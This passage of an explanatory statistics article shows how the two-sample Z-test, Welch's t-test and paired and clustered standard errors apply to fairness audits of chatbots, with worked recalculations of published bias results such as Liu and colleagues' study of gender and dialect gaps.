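# The two-sample Z-test for group differences in model scores, and when its normal approximation holds

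## Scores, groups and the hypothesis being tested

The two-sample Z-test assesses whether two groups have different averages. An analyst takes a sample from each group, finds the difference between the sample averages, and compares it with the variation expected from sampling alone. If the difference is large relative to that variation, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the groups have the same average. In audits of AI systems, the samples consist of model outputs, and the groups usually differ in a demographic attribute, as with prompts about men and prompts about women, or messages in two dialects of English. The auditor wants to know whether the model serves one group worse than the other. Most of these models produce text, which the auditor must first convert into numbers.

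### From a prompt to a score

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (*Does Gender Matter?*, 2019) compared how dialogue systems (chatbots) respond to prompts that signal different groups. They took remarks from Twitter and replaced "he" with "she", or "this" with "dis" to signal African American English. One model answered a remark about a man's cute laugh with a compliment, but when the same remark was about a woman, it called her "kinda evil".

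Last, a tool scores the response. For sentiment they used VADER, a public program that rates a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). VADER can be inaccurate on very short texts, so they counted a response as positive only above 0.8 and as negative only below −0.8. For politeness they used a classifier that marks each response as offensive or not, a score of 1 or 0. The average of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so a test that compares averages can also compare rates.

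Some measures give one number for a whole group, with no separate score for each reply. One is Liu and colleagues' measure of how varied the replies were, which is the share of distinct words and word pairs among all the words the model produced for a group. They report no Z-statistic for it.

The method has changed little since then. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) pairs prompts with identity descriptors and still scores the replies with VADER. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists an evaluation of "first-person fairness" (fairness toward the chatbot's user) among the company's release tests.

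### Fairness as equal expected scores

Liu and colleagues call a model fair for groups A and B, in terms of a given measurement, when

$$\mathbb{E}[M(D(C_A))] = \mathbb{E}[M(D(C_B))]$$

Here $C_A$ is a prompt that signals group A, $D(C_A)$ is the model's response to it, and $M$ is the tool that scores the response. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected score, which is the average over all prompts of that kind that the auditor might have used, including those left out of the audit. The two expected scores are usually written $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same definition to today's language models.

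The Z-test tests the null hypothesis that $\mu_A = \mu_B$ against the two-sided alternative that $\mu_A \neq \mu_B$.

Because fairness is defined "in terms of a given measurement", the same model can look fair or unfair on the same prompts depending on $M$. One of the models that Liu and colleagues tested showed no clear gender gap in how often its replies used career words, yet 40.1% of its replies to the female prompts were offensive, against 36.8% for the male ones. A library-chatbot audit, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), acknowledges a similar limit in its own method, which looks for differences in wording, since two replies can be worded alike and still differ in how much they help.

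Even with the right measurement, equal averages are a weak standard of fairness. Suppose a model rates résumés from 0 to 1. Every applicant in group A gets 0.5, while half of group B get 0 and the other half get 1. The averages are equal, so the model meets the standard, but an employer who interviews only people above 0.7 would interview nobody from group A.

Averages can also hide what happens to particular people. If a model gives women worse answers about engineering and better ones about childcare, the two gaps can cancel out in the average. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the explanations models gave for decisions about people from different groups. The gap in reading difficulty had a mean of 2.0 school grades and a median of 1.3, so a minority of pairings had gaps well above the typical one. The paper warns that some pairings can get highly unequal explanations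 even when the average disparity is moderate.

### When the scoring tool is biased

The equation also doesn't account for errors in $M$, which is probably its most serious omission. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English through a widely used toxicity classifier, and the mean scores were 0.279 and 0.148. An auditor who used that classifier on a chatbot that mirrors its users' dialect could find a large gap between groups even if the chatbot were equally polite to everyone.

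Ghimire's two sets contain different tweets, and he assumed that all of them were benign, so part of the gap could be a real difference in content. In a cleaner comparison from the same paper, a sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a lady scores 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" scores 0.90. This is a single example, but older evidence points the same way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Human annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect, so some of the bias seems to come from the human labels.

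A biased classifier can hide a gap between groups or create a false one. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four language-model classifiers hateful and harmless sentences that were identical except for the group named. All four had balanced accuracy above 0.95, which most auditors would accept, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of the two often explained its misses by describing the statement as personal dislike. An audit using such a classifier would undercount hateful output about women and might find no gap when women fare worse.

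Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that the tool applies the same standard to every group. Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because the tool makes the same error in each new batch. The auditor has to check the tool separately, ideally on matched sentences like those of Wang and Song.

### Different prompts or parallel prompts

To get the two sets of scores, an auditor can either collect different prompts for each group, as Ghimire did with tweets, or use parallel prompts, which are identical except for the words that signal the group.

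Different prompts can come straight from real users, but the groups may then differ in what they ask as well as in who they are. Parallel prompts avoid this problem but are less realistic. For example, the word list of Liu and colleagues replaces "very good" with "supafly", and a sentence altered that way may not resemble anything a speaker of African American English would type.

Treating paired scores as separate samples can change the test result. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in speech, includes a transcription task in which a male and a female voice read the same content. It applies two tests to the error rates, one that treats the male and female recordings as separate samples and one that uses the difference within each pair. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the paired test found a significant difference, with the female voices transcribed better. For Qwen2-Audio Instruct,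 only the unpaired test found one.

### A test on twenty scores

In this invented example, an auditor sends a chatbot ten prompts from users with male names (group A) and ten different prompts from users with female names (group B), then scores each reply for sentiment between −1 and 1.

| Group | Scores | Sample mean | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
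| B | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.047 |

The sample mean is the average of a group's scores and estimates the expected score. The sample variance measures spread. It is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. For group A, this is 0.30 / 9 = 0.033. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.18 for group A and 0.22 for group B.

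Group A's replies are warmer by 0.15 on average. Another twenty prompts would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value due to sampling. For a single mean, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, which gives 0.058 for A and 0.069 for B. For the gap between the two means, it is 0.090. The Z-statistic is the difference in sample means divided by its standard error, so here it is 1.67.

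To judge whether 1.67 is a lot, the auditor needs to know how Z behaves when the null hypothesis is true. The central limit theorem, which holds that the average of many independent scores follows a roughly normal distribution almost whatever the distribution of the single scores, is the reason the bell-shaped normal curve appears. (Ten scores per group is not many, so the approximation is rough in this example.)

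The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed. The area under the normal curve above 1.67 and below −1.67 totals 0.095. So a fair chatbot would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one audit out of ten.

The auditor compares the p-value with a significance level chosen in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is lower. Liu and colleagues call a model unfair on a measurement when the p-value is below 0.05. In the invented audit, the p-value of 0.095 is above 0.05, so the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis.

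The test can reject a null hypothesis that is true, or miss a real difference. The probability of the first error is the false alarm rate, which equals the significance level if the normal approximation holds. At a level of 0.05, one fair model in twenty would then fail on average. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a stated size. If the chatbot's true gap were 0.15, with the same variances as in the table, an audit with ten scores per group would detect it only about 39% of the time, so the auditor who found no difference with twenty scores has only weak evidence that there is none. With forty scores per group, the audit would detect it about 92% of the time.

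### Two misreadings of the p-value

The p-value of 0.095 is calculated by assuming that the chatbot is fair, so it can't be read as a 9.5% chance that the chatbot is fair. That chance also depends on how common unfair chatbots are, which the p-value leaves out. Suppose 80 of 100 chatbots are fair and 20 have a true gap of 0.15, and each is given the ten-score test. About 4 of the fair ones fail (5% of 80), and so do about 8 of the unfair ones (39% of 20). About a third of the chatbots that fail are therefore fair, even though every failure had a p-value below 0.05.

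A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the model is fair either. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that the same data would not be unusual under many other hypotheses. In the invented audit, the observed gap of 0.15 is exactly as far from a true gap of 0.30 as it is from zero, so the scores are equally compatible with both. Greenland and colleagues add that a small p-value may come from a failure of some other assumption, for example when the analyst ran several analyses and reported the one with the smallest p-value.

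Experts also make these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret such results. In one study, participants judged six false statements about a significant result, and 80% of the methodology instructors got at least one wrong.

The second common misreading is that the p-value measures the size of the gap. The American Statistical Association rejected this in a 2016 statement, whose principles appear in Epidemiology Monitor's *Growing Concern About Statistical Errors Triggers Statement*. The p-value depends on both the gap and the standard error, which shrinks as the auditor collects more scores. With forty scores per group and the same means and variances, the gap in the invented audit would still be 0.15, but the p-value would drop from 0.095 to about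 0.0008.

In a very large audit, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues fed 300,000 pairs of parallel prompts to one of their models and found positive replies to 2.616% of the male prompts and 2.526% of the female ones. The gap is less than one reply in a thousand, but its p-value was 0.028, below the 0.05 level. A reader who sees only the p-value can't tell a gap this small from one that users would notice, so an audit also has to report the gap itself.

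## Calculating the Z-statistic and the p-value

In the invented audit of twenty scores, group A's mean has a standard error of 0.058 and group B's has 0.069. The gap between the two means has a standard error of 0.090, which is more than either but well short of their sum, 0.127. The formula for the Z-statistic combines them:

$$Z = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{S_A^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{S_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

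The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the group means. $S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$ are the two groups' sample variances, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their numbers of scores.

### Why the variances add

Suppose the auditor could repeat the audit many times with fresh prompts. Each time, group A's sample mean would miss its expected score by some error $a$, and group B's would miss by some error $b$. The gap would then miss by $a - b$, and the square of that is

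$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 - 2ab + b^2$$

Over all the repeats, the average of $a^2$ is the variance of group A's mean, and the average of $b^2$ is the variance of group B's mean. If the two samples are independent, the average of $ab$ is zero, because an unusually high mean in group A comes with a high one in group B as often as with a low one. So the middle term drops out and the variances add. They add even though the auditor subtracts the means, since $b^2$ is positive whatever the sign of $b$. University of Chicago lecture slides derive the formula the same way, with the middle term as a covariance that equals zero under independence. (Parallel prompts put that assumption in doubt, and the formula ignores the pairing.)

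The same reasoning shows why each variance is divided by its own group size. If single scores in group A have variance $\sigma_A^2$, the sum of $n_A$ independent scores has variance $n_A\sigma_A^2$. The mean is that sum divided by $n_A$. Variance is in squared units, so dividing the sum by $n_A$ divides its variance by $n_A^2$, and the mean has variance $\sigma_A^2/n_A$. In the invented audit, this gives 0.0333/10 = 0.0033 for group A and 0.0472/10 = 0.0047 for group B. They add up to 0.0081, and the square root is 0.090.

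The appendix to *AHELM* gives this formula with the group sizes squared, which is almost certainly a notation error. Using that version in the hypothetical audit would give a standard error of 0.028 and raise Z from 1.67 to 5.3.

### Putting sample variances in place of true ones

The derivation uses the true variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, which the auditor doesn't know, so the formula for Z uses the sample variances instead. This substitution needs some justification.

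Scores in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true expected score, because the sample mean is the point that minimizes the sum of squared distances. Dividing that sum by $n$ would therefore underestimate the variance on average, so we divide by $n-1$, which removes the bias exactly.

The sample variance can still differ from the true variance in any one audit. For normally distributed scores, its typical error is $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$ times the true variance, which is 47% of the true variance with ten scores and about 0.26% with 300,000.

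To see what this does to Z, write it as the product of two ratios:

$$Z = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\text{true standard error}} \times \frac{\text{true standard error}}{\text{estimated standard error}}$$

Under the null hypothesis, as the samples grow, the left-hand ratio approaches a standard normal distribution by the central limit theorem, and the right-hand ratio approaches 1. By Slutsky's theorem, their product then also approaches a standard normal distribution. The textbook chapter *Slutsky's Theorem* uses the theorem in this way to prove that a t-statistic is approximately normal in large samples. However, the theorem does not give a sample size at which the approximation becomes good enough.

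### The p-value and the confidence interval

For a two-sided test the p-value is

$$p = 2\,(1 - \Phi(|Z|))$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $z$. With Z = 1.67 the area to the right is 0.047. The formula doubles it because a gap of the same size in group B's favour would have counted equally against the null hypothesis, and the result is 0.095. An auditor who tested only whether group A does better would report 0.047 from the same scores, so the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test has to come before the data.

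The p-value falls below 0.05 when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The same number gives a 95% confidence interval for the true gap:

$$(\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B) \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard error}$$

In the invented audit, the 95% confidence interval is 0.15 ± 0.176, or −0.03 to 0.33. It contains every true gap that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would fail to reject, so it includes zero exactly when the p-value is above 0.05. If the normal approximation holds, about 95% of the intervals from many repeats of the audit would contain the true gap. The interval is usually more useful than the p-value because it is in the units of the score. Here the chatbot could be slightly warmer to group B or much warmer to group A.

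### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test is the version of this calculation that most statistical software offers. MathWorld's *Two-Sample t-Test* prints its formula, and for a null hypothesis of equal means it is the same expression as Z. Only the reference curve differs. In place of the normal curve, Welch's test uses Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails to allow for the error in the sample variances. A number called the degrees of freedom sets how fat they are:

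$$\text{df} = \frac{\left(S_A^2/n_A + S_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(S_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(S_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

Navarro and Foxcroft give this formula in their statistics textbook and note that the result needn't be a whole number. For the invented audit it is 17.5, and the p-value rises from 0.095 to about 0.11. With hundreds of thousands of scores per group, the t-distribution is practically the same as the normal curve, so the two tests give practically the same p-value.

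The older Student's t-test assumes that both groups have the same true variance and estimates it from all the scores together. When the groups are the same size, its statistic equals Welch's, and only the degrees of freedom differ. The choice of test matters more when the group sizes differ. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) argue that Welch's test should be the default, because it controls the false alarm rate better when variances differ and loses little when they are equal. De Winter argues the opposite in the supplementary data for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*. He thinks that equal means and unequal variances are often implausible together, and suggests comparing whole distributions.

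His objection seems weaker for fairness audits. The imaginary résumé model, which gives group A identical scores and group B zeros and ones, has equal group means but very unequal variances. Comparing whole distributions would flag the model, and many auditors would welcome that, but the comparison would not test whether expected scores are equal.

### When the scores are ones and zeros

When every score is 0 or 1, the sample mean is a rate, $\hat{p}$. The variance then follows from the rate alone. A share $p$ of the scores lies $1-p$ above the mean and the rest lie $p$ below it, so the variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. This gives the two-proportion Z-test:

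$$Z = \frac{\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}_A(1-\hat{p}_A)}{n_A} + \dfrac{\hat{p}_B(1-\hat{p}_B)}{n_B}}}$$

(Replacing $n$ with $n-1$ makes no visible difference in a large sample.) Anyone with the two rates and group sizes can therefore check a published result.

This is the unpooled form. The pooled form starts from the null hypothesis. If the two expected rates are equal, there is only one rate to estimate, and the best estimate, $\hat{p}$, is the share of ones among all the scores from both groups. The standard error becomes

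$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}$$

Textbooks usually recommend the pooled form for the test and the unpooled form for the confidence interval, because we can't assume the gap is zero when estimating it. The square of the pooled Z is the standard chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table.

When group sizes are unequal, the pooled and unpooled forms can lead to different conclusions about significance at the 5% level. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 offensive replies to 900 prompts from group A (10%) and 17 to 100 prompts from group B (17%). The unpooled Z has an absolute value of 1.80, with a p-value of 0.072, while the pooled Z has an absolute value of 2.15, with a p-value of 0.032. The pooled rate, 10.7%, mostly reflects the larger group, so the pooled form assigns group B a smaller variance than its own replies suggest. If an auditor calculates both before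 picking one, that choice can determine whether the difference is reported as significant.

### Twenty tests on two chatbots

Liu and colleagues used the unpooled formula throughout. They tested two models that they had trained on about 2.5 million short Twitter conversations. The generative model, a Seq2Seq recurrent neural network, wrote its replies word by word. The retrieval model, a small Transformer, chose each reply from 500,000 utterances in the training data.

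The test prompts came from a separate Twitter collection, and each comparison used 300,000 parallel pairs. The gender comparison was between male and female words, and the race comparison was between Standard English (labeled "white" in the study) and African American English (labeled "black").

Besides measuring the rates of offensive, positive and negative replies, they counted words from two lists in each reply. The lists held career words and family words for gender, and pleasant and unpleasant words for race. Two models, two comparisons and five measures give twenty Z-statistics. The results for the three rates follow, with Z in brackets. A negative Z means the rate was higher for the group named last.

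| Comparison | Offensive replies (%) | Positive replies (%) | Negative replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, male / female | 36.763 / 40.098 (−26.6) | 2.616 / 2.526 (2.2) | 0.714 / 1.149 (−17.6) |
| Retrieval model, male / female | 21.081 / 23.758 (−24.9) | 11.679 / 10.882 (9.8) | 1.859 / 1.961 (−2.9) |
| Generative model, Standard / African American English | 26.080 / 27.104 (−9.0) | 2.513 / 2.062 (11.7) | 0.394 / 0.465 (−4.2) |
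| Retrieval model, Standard / African American English | 12.405 / 16.408 (−44.2) | 10.697 / 9.669 (13.2) | 1.380 / 1.538 (−5.1) |

All twelve gaps disfavor female prompts or prompts in African American English. The word counts mostly show the same pattern. The generative model used 0.0351 family words per reply to female prompts and 0.0216 to male ones (Z = −18.8). Its small gap in career words, 0.0034 for male prompts and 0.0030 for female ones, was the only one of the twenty with a p-value above 0.05 (Z = 1.25, p = 0.21). Liu and colleagues did not correct for running twenty tests, but a correction could change the conclusions only for the weakest results.

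The Z of largest magnitude in the study, −55.0, came from the generative model's use of unpleasant words, which averaged 0.0808 per reply to Standard English prompts and 0.1340 per reply to African American English prompts. The list of unpleasant words includes "ass" and "sick", which are often neutral or even friendly in casual speech, so a model that matched the prompt's register could score badly without being hostile.

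### Two of the results by hand

In the gender comparison for the generative model, 36.763% of the replies to male prompts and 40.098% of the replies to female prompts were offensive. With 300,000 prompts per group, the difference is about 10,000 replies.

1. The variance of a single score is 0.36763 × 0.63237 = 0.23248 for male prompts and 0.40098 × 0.59902 = 0.24020 for female ones.
2. Their sum is 0.47267. Dividing by 300,000 gives 0.0000015756, and the square root of that is 0.0012552, or about an eighth of a percentage point.
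3. The gap is 0.36763 − 0.40098 = −0.03335.
4. Z is −0.03335 / 0.0012552 = −26.57, and the published value is −26.569.

The pooled form would have given −26.553, so the choice between the two forms hardly matters with equal groups of this size. The p-value has more than 150 zeros after the decimal point, and Liu and colleagues report it as below 0.00001. The 95% confidence interval is much easier to use. It puts the model at 3.1 to 3.6 percentage points more likely to give an offensive reply to a female prompt.

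Positive sentiment is a closer case, with rates of 2.616% for male prompts and 2.526% for female ones. The two variances are 0.025476 and 0.024622, and the standard error is 0.00040865. Dividing the gap of 0.0009 by the standard error gives a Z of 2.20, while the published value is 2.194. The small difference comes from rounding. The printed rates give a gap of 270 replies, but each rate is accurate only to within one or two replies, and a gap of 269 gives 2.194. Either way, the p-value is 0.028. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.17 percentage points, and the test doesn't show whether a gap of that size matters in practice.

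The study also reports each gap as a percentage of the male (or Standard English) rate, so the same gap of 0.09 percentage points appears as a 3.4% difference. A reader who mistakes this for 3.4 percentage points will think the gap is almost forty times larger than it is.

Readers can't recalculate the word-count results this way, because a reply may contain several listed words and the variance then can't be calculated from the average alone. But since Z is the gap divided by its standard error, they can recover the standard error by dividing the gap by Z. For family words this is 0.0135 / 18.8 = 0.0007, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.015 extra family words per reply to female prompts. This works for any audit that gives a gap and a Z but no interval.

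### The retest after debiasing

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from the generative model. They left the retrieval model alone, since its owner could simply delete biased replies from the pool.

One method, counterpart data augmentation, adds to the training data a copy of each conversation that contains a listed word, with the word replaced by its counterpart. This expanded the data from 2,580,433 conversations to 4,197,883. The other method, word embedding regularization, adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the distance between the embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words) of a word and its counterpart.

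They trained a new model with each method and repeated the tests. These are the gender results for the model trained on the augmented data, beside those for the original model.

| Measure | Original, male / female | p | Augmented, male / female | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 36.763 / 40.098 | < 0.00001 | 35.815 / 37.346 | < 0.00001 |
| Positive replies (%) | 2.616 / 2.526 | 0.028 | 1.885 / 1.695 | < 0.00001 |
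| Negative replies (%) | 0.714 / 1.149 | < 0.00001 | 0.644 / 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Career words per reply | 0.0034 / 0.0030 | 0.210 | 0.0001 / 0.0002 | 0.184 |
| Family words per reply | 0.0216 / 0.0351 | < 0.00001 | 0.0027 / 0.0029 | 0.480 |

Liu and colleagues write that the differences between groups are "not statistically significant anymore" after debiasing, but two of the five clearly are significant. A hand calculation gives a Z of −12.3 for the offence gap and 5.5 for the positive-sentiment gap. The offence gap shrank from 3.3 to 1.5 percentage points after debiasing, but the positive-sentiment gap grew from 0.09 to 0.19 points, or from 3.4% to 10.1% of the male rate.

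Their sentence does hold for race, where all ten p-values in the retest, five for each method, are above 0.10. It also holds for negative sentiment and family words in the table. But the family-word result is less impressive than it looks, because the augmented model used family words about 90% less often with both groups, which leaves little room for a gap.

### Why identical answers give Z = 0 and p = 1

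The gender results for the model with regularized embeddings look strange. The offence rate is 22.98% for both male and female prompts, the other four measures also match to the last printed digit, and every p-value is 1.0.

The gap is zero, and the standard error is positive because some replies are offensive and others aren't, so Z is 0. Every possible gap is at least as extreme as zero, so the p-value is 1. Two sets of quite different replies with equal rates of offensive replies would produce the same result.

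In this case the replies themselves were probably identical. The penalty pulls the embeddings of "he" and "she" together, and once they coincide, the two prompts in a pair are the same input to the model. If the model chooses its words without randomness, it must give the same reply to both. This satisfies the definition of fairness as equal expected scores, but only because the model can no longer distinguish "he" from "she". Liu and colleagues warn that this may also make the replies less varied.

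Because the formula treats paired replies as independent, it gives the gap of zero a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, and so an interval of about ±0.21, even though the two sets of replies would have been identical on any sample of prompts.

### The same calculation on current models

Both chatbots are obsolete, and their offence rates are no guide to how a 2026 assistant behaves, but researchers still use this kind of test on newer models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, ran two-sample t-tests on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, used Welch's t-test on the advice that three models, including Qwen-3.6-27B, gave to users with different Chilean names.

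*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) applies the two-proportion form of the test to the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018. The caption to its results describes every effect as significant at p < 0.0001, but the table includes a gap between female and male cases with Z = 2.03 and p = 0.0425. As with the debiasing claim of Liu and colleagues, the reported numbers are more reliable than the summary of them.

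Bolzoni and Capraro report means with their standard errors, so their results are easy to check. They showed each model phrases written in the style of a child, half of them stereotypically feminine ("My favorit toy is my doll Molly!") and half masculine, and asked it to imagine the writer. A score of 0 means that the model always chose the stereotypical gender, and 1 that it always chose the opposite one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.311 on the feminine phrases, with a standard error of 0.092, and 0.013 on the masculine ones, with a standard error of 0.009. So it imagined a boy writing a feminine phrase much more often than a girl writing a masculine one.

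The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.092^2 + 0.009^2} = 0.092$. Dividing the gap of 0.298 by this gives 3.2, in line with the published 3.23. Bolzoni and Capraro used Student's t-test, with 38 degrees of freedom for the 40 phrases, and report p = 0.003. The normal distribution would give 0.001. Welch's test would give about 0.004, because nearly all the variation comes from the feminine phrases, which reduces the degrees of freedom to about 19. All three p-values lead to the same conclusion, but with twenty scores per group they still depend on the distribution used.

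Abeliuk and colleagues report gaps in standard deviations, which can also be converted to a Z-statistic. In their employment prompts, a second model rated the helpfulness of GPT-4o mini's advice from 1 to 5. Users with high-status names got advice rated 0.26 standard deviations more helpful. The design has 180 replies for high-status names and 174 for low-status ones, so the standard error, in the same units, is $\sqrt{1/180 + 1/174} = 0.106$. The Z-statistic is about 2.4 and the p-value about 0.015, which fits the published "p < .05".

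Z is undefined when every score in both groups is the same, because the difference in means and both sample variances are zero, which makes Z zero divided by zero. Bolzoni and Capraro also asked each model, 50 times per version, whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 ("strongly disagree") every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 ("strongly agree") every time, so Z is undefined for all three. The debiased chatbot's replies also matched between groups, but they varied from prompt to prompt, so its sample variances were not zero.

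The statistic can still be calculated when only one group's scores are constant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the abuse of a man 7 every time and the abuse of a woman 1.48 on average. The variation in its answers about women kept the denominator above zero, and the t-statistic was −35.13. But if a model answered 1 every time for women and 7 every time for men, the denominator would be zero, and software might return an error or a blank for the largest possible difference on the scale. Where the statistic was undefined, Bolzoni and Capraro reported the means, the zero spread and the number of answers instead.

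## Paired prompts, repeated samples and the standard error

The Z formula adds the two groups' variances, which requires independent scores so that the middle term of $(a-b)^2$ averages to zero. Fairness audits often break this requirement in two ways that have opposite effects, and many do both at once. Using parallel prompts correlates the scores of group A with those of group B, which makes the usual standard error too large and can hide a real gap. Using the same name, voice or template many times correlates the scores within a group, which makes the standard error too small and produces false positives.

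### The standard error of a paired difference

A remark about a rude neighbor probably gets a harsher reply than a remark about a birthday, whichever pronoun it contains. If an audit happens to include many rude neighbors, both sample means will be too low, and part of that error cancels when the auditor subtracts one mean from the other. The middle term, $-2ab$, then no longer averages to zero, and the variance of the gap is

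$$\frac{S_A^2 + S_B^2 - 2S_{AB}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $S_{AB}$ is the sample covariance, which is positive when the two scores in a pair tend to be high or low together. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

The auditor can get the same number more easily by subtracting the scores within each pair, finding the variance of the differences, and dividing it by $n$. Suppose the prompts in the invented audit of twenty scores had been parallel, paired in the order the table lists the scores. The ten differences would be 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Their mean is still 0.15, because pairing doesn't change the gap. Their variance is 0.065, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.065/10} = 0.081$ instead of 0.090. Z rises from 1.67 to 1.86, and the p-value falls from 0.095 to 0.063.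 The improvement is small because the correlation between the paired scores is only 0.2.

If the two groups have equal variances and the correlation is $r$, pairing multiplies Z by $1/\sqrt{1-r}$. At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.41, so the Z of 2.19 that Liu and colleagues reported for positive replies to male and female prompts would have been 3.10, with a p-value of 0.002 instead of 0.028. The actual correlation cannot be calculated from the published rates. If it were 0.5, any gap with an unpaired Z between 1.39 and 1.96 would be significant in the paired test but not in the unpaired one.

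Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced this formula to researchers who evaluate language models. He considers two models answering the same questions, where the scores correlate because both models find the same questions hard, but the arithmetic is the same for one model answering two versions of a prompt. (In his worked example with a correlation of 0.5, he puts the reduction in variance at a third. His own formula gives a half.) He recommends publishing the correlation along with the two standard errors, because readers can then calculate the paired standard error themselves:

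$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Randomness in the replies lowers the correlation between paired scores. Suppose a fair model's chance of giving an offensive reply is the same for both versions of each prompt and varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across prompts. A single score of 0 or 1 then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between prompts and 1/6 from randomness in the replies. The two scores in a pair share only the variance from the prompts, so their correlation is 1/3. If the auditor averages ten replies to each prompt, the variance from randomness falls to 1/60 and the correlation rises to 0.83.

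In *AHELM*'s transcription task, the paired and independent tests disagreed about two models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the paired test covers only 131 pairs of recordings and the independent test covers all 647 recordings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the t-statistic was 2.30 in the paired test (p = 0.02) and 0.95 in the independent one (p = 0.34). The paired test could give stronger evidence from fewer recordings if some sentences are hard to transcribe in any voice, since pairing removes that variation. For Qwen2-Audio Instruct, the paired statistic was −0.19 (p = 0.85) and the independent one was 2.13 (p = 0.03). The gap in the full set may come partly from the sentences, since men and women may not have read the same ones equally often. The paired test comes closer to measuring what an auditor wants to know, which is whether the model transcribes the same content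 equally well in both voices.

### Many scores from one name

Suppose an auditor tests 20 male names and 20 female names with 50 prompts each, which gives 1,000 scores per group. The model may respond a little more warmly to Emily than to Gertrude whatever the prompt, since a name also hints at age and class. Emily's 50 scores then form a cluster, in which scores are more similar to one another than to the scores of other names. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the correlation between two scores from the same cluster.

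To see how this affects the standard error, take a cluster of $m$ scores, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum is $m\sigma^2$ plus a covariance of $\text{ICC}\cdot\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different scores. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the cluster's mean:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It is 1 when the ICC is 0, so the ordinary formula is correct. When the ICC is 1, it equals $m$, and each name provides only as much information as a single score, however many prompts the auditor sends.

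An ICC of 0.05 means that names account for only 5% of the variance in scores, but with 50 prompts per name the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.45 ≈ 1.86, so a Z of 3.0 falls to about 1.6 and the p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.11.

The 1,000 scores in each group give about as much precision as 290 independent ones. Sending ten times as many prompts would raise that number only to 385, and it could never exceed 400 (20 names divided by the ICC). To get a much more precise result, the auditor has to add names.

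Correcting for pairing alone can make things worse. Suppose all 40 names get the same 50 prompts, and that half of the variance in the scores comes from the prompts, 5% from the names and 45% from chance. The same gap then gives four different values of Z:

| Calculation | Z |
|---|---|
| All scores treated as independent | 3.0 |
| Paired by prompt, names ignored | 4.2 |
| Clustered by name, pairing ignored | 1.6 |
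| Both taken into account | 1.7 |

An auditor who had just learned about pairing would report 4.2, which is further from the correct value than the figure an auditor unaware of pairing would report.

### Clustered standard errors

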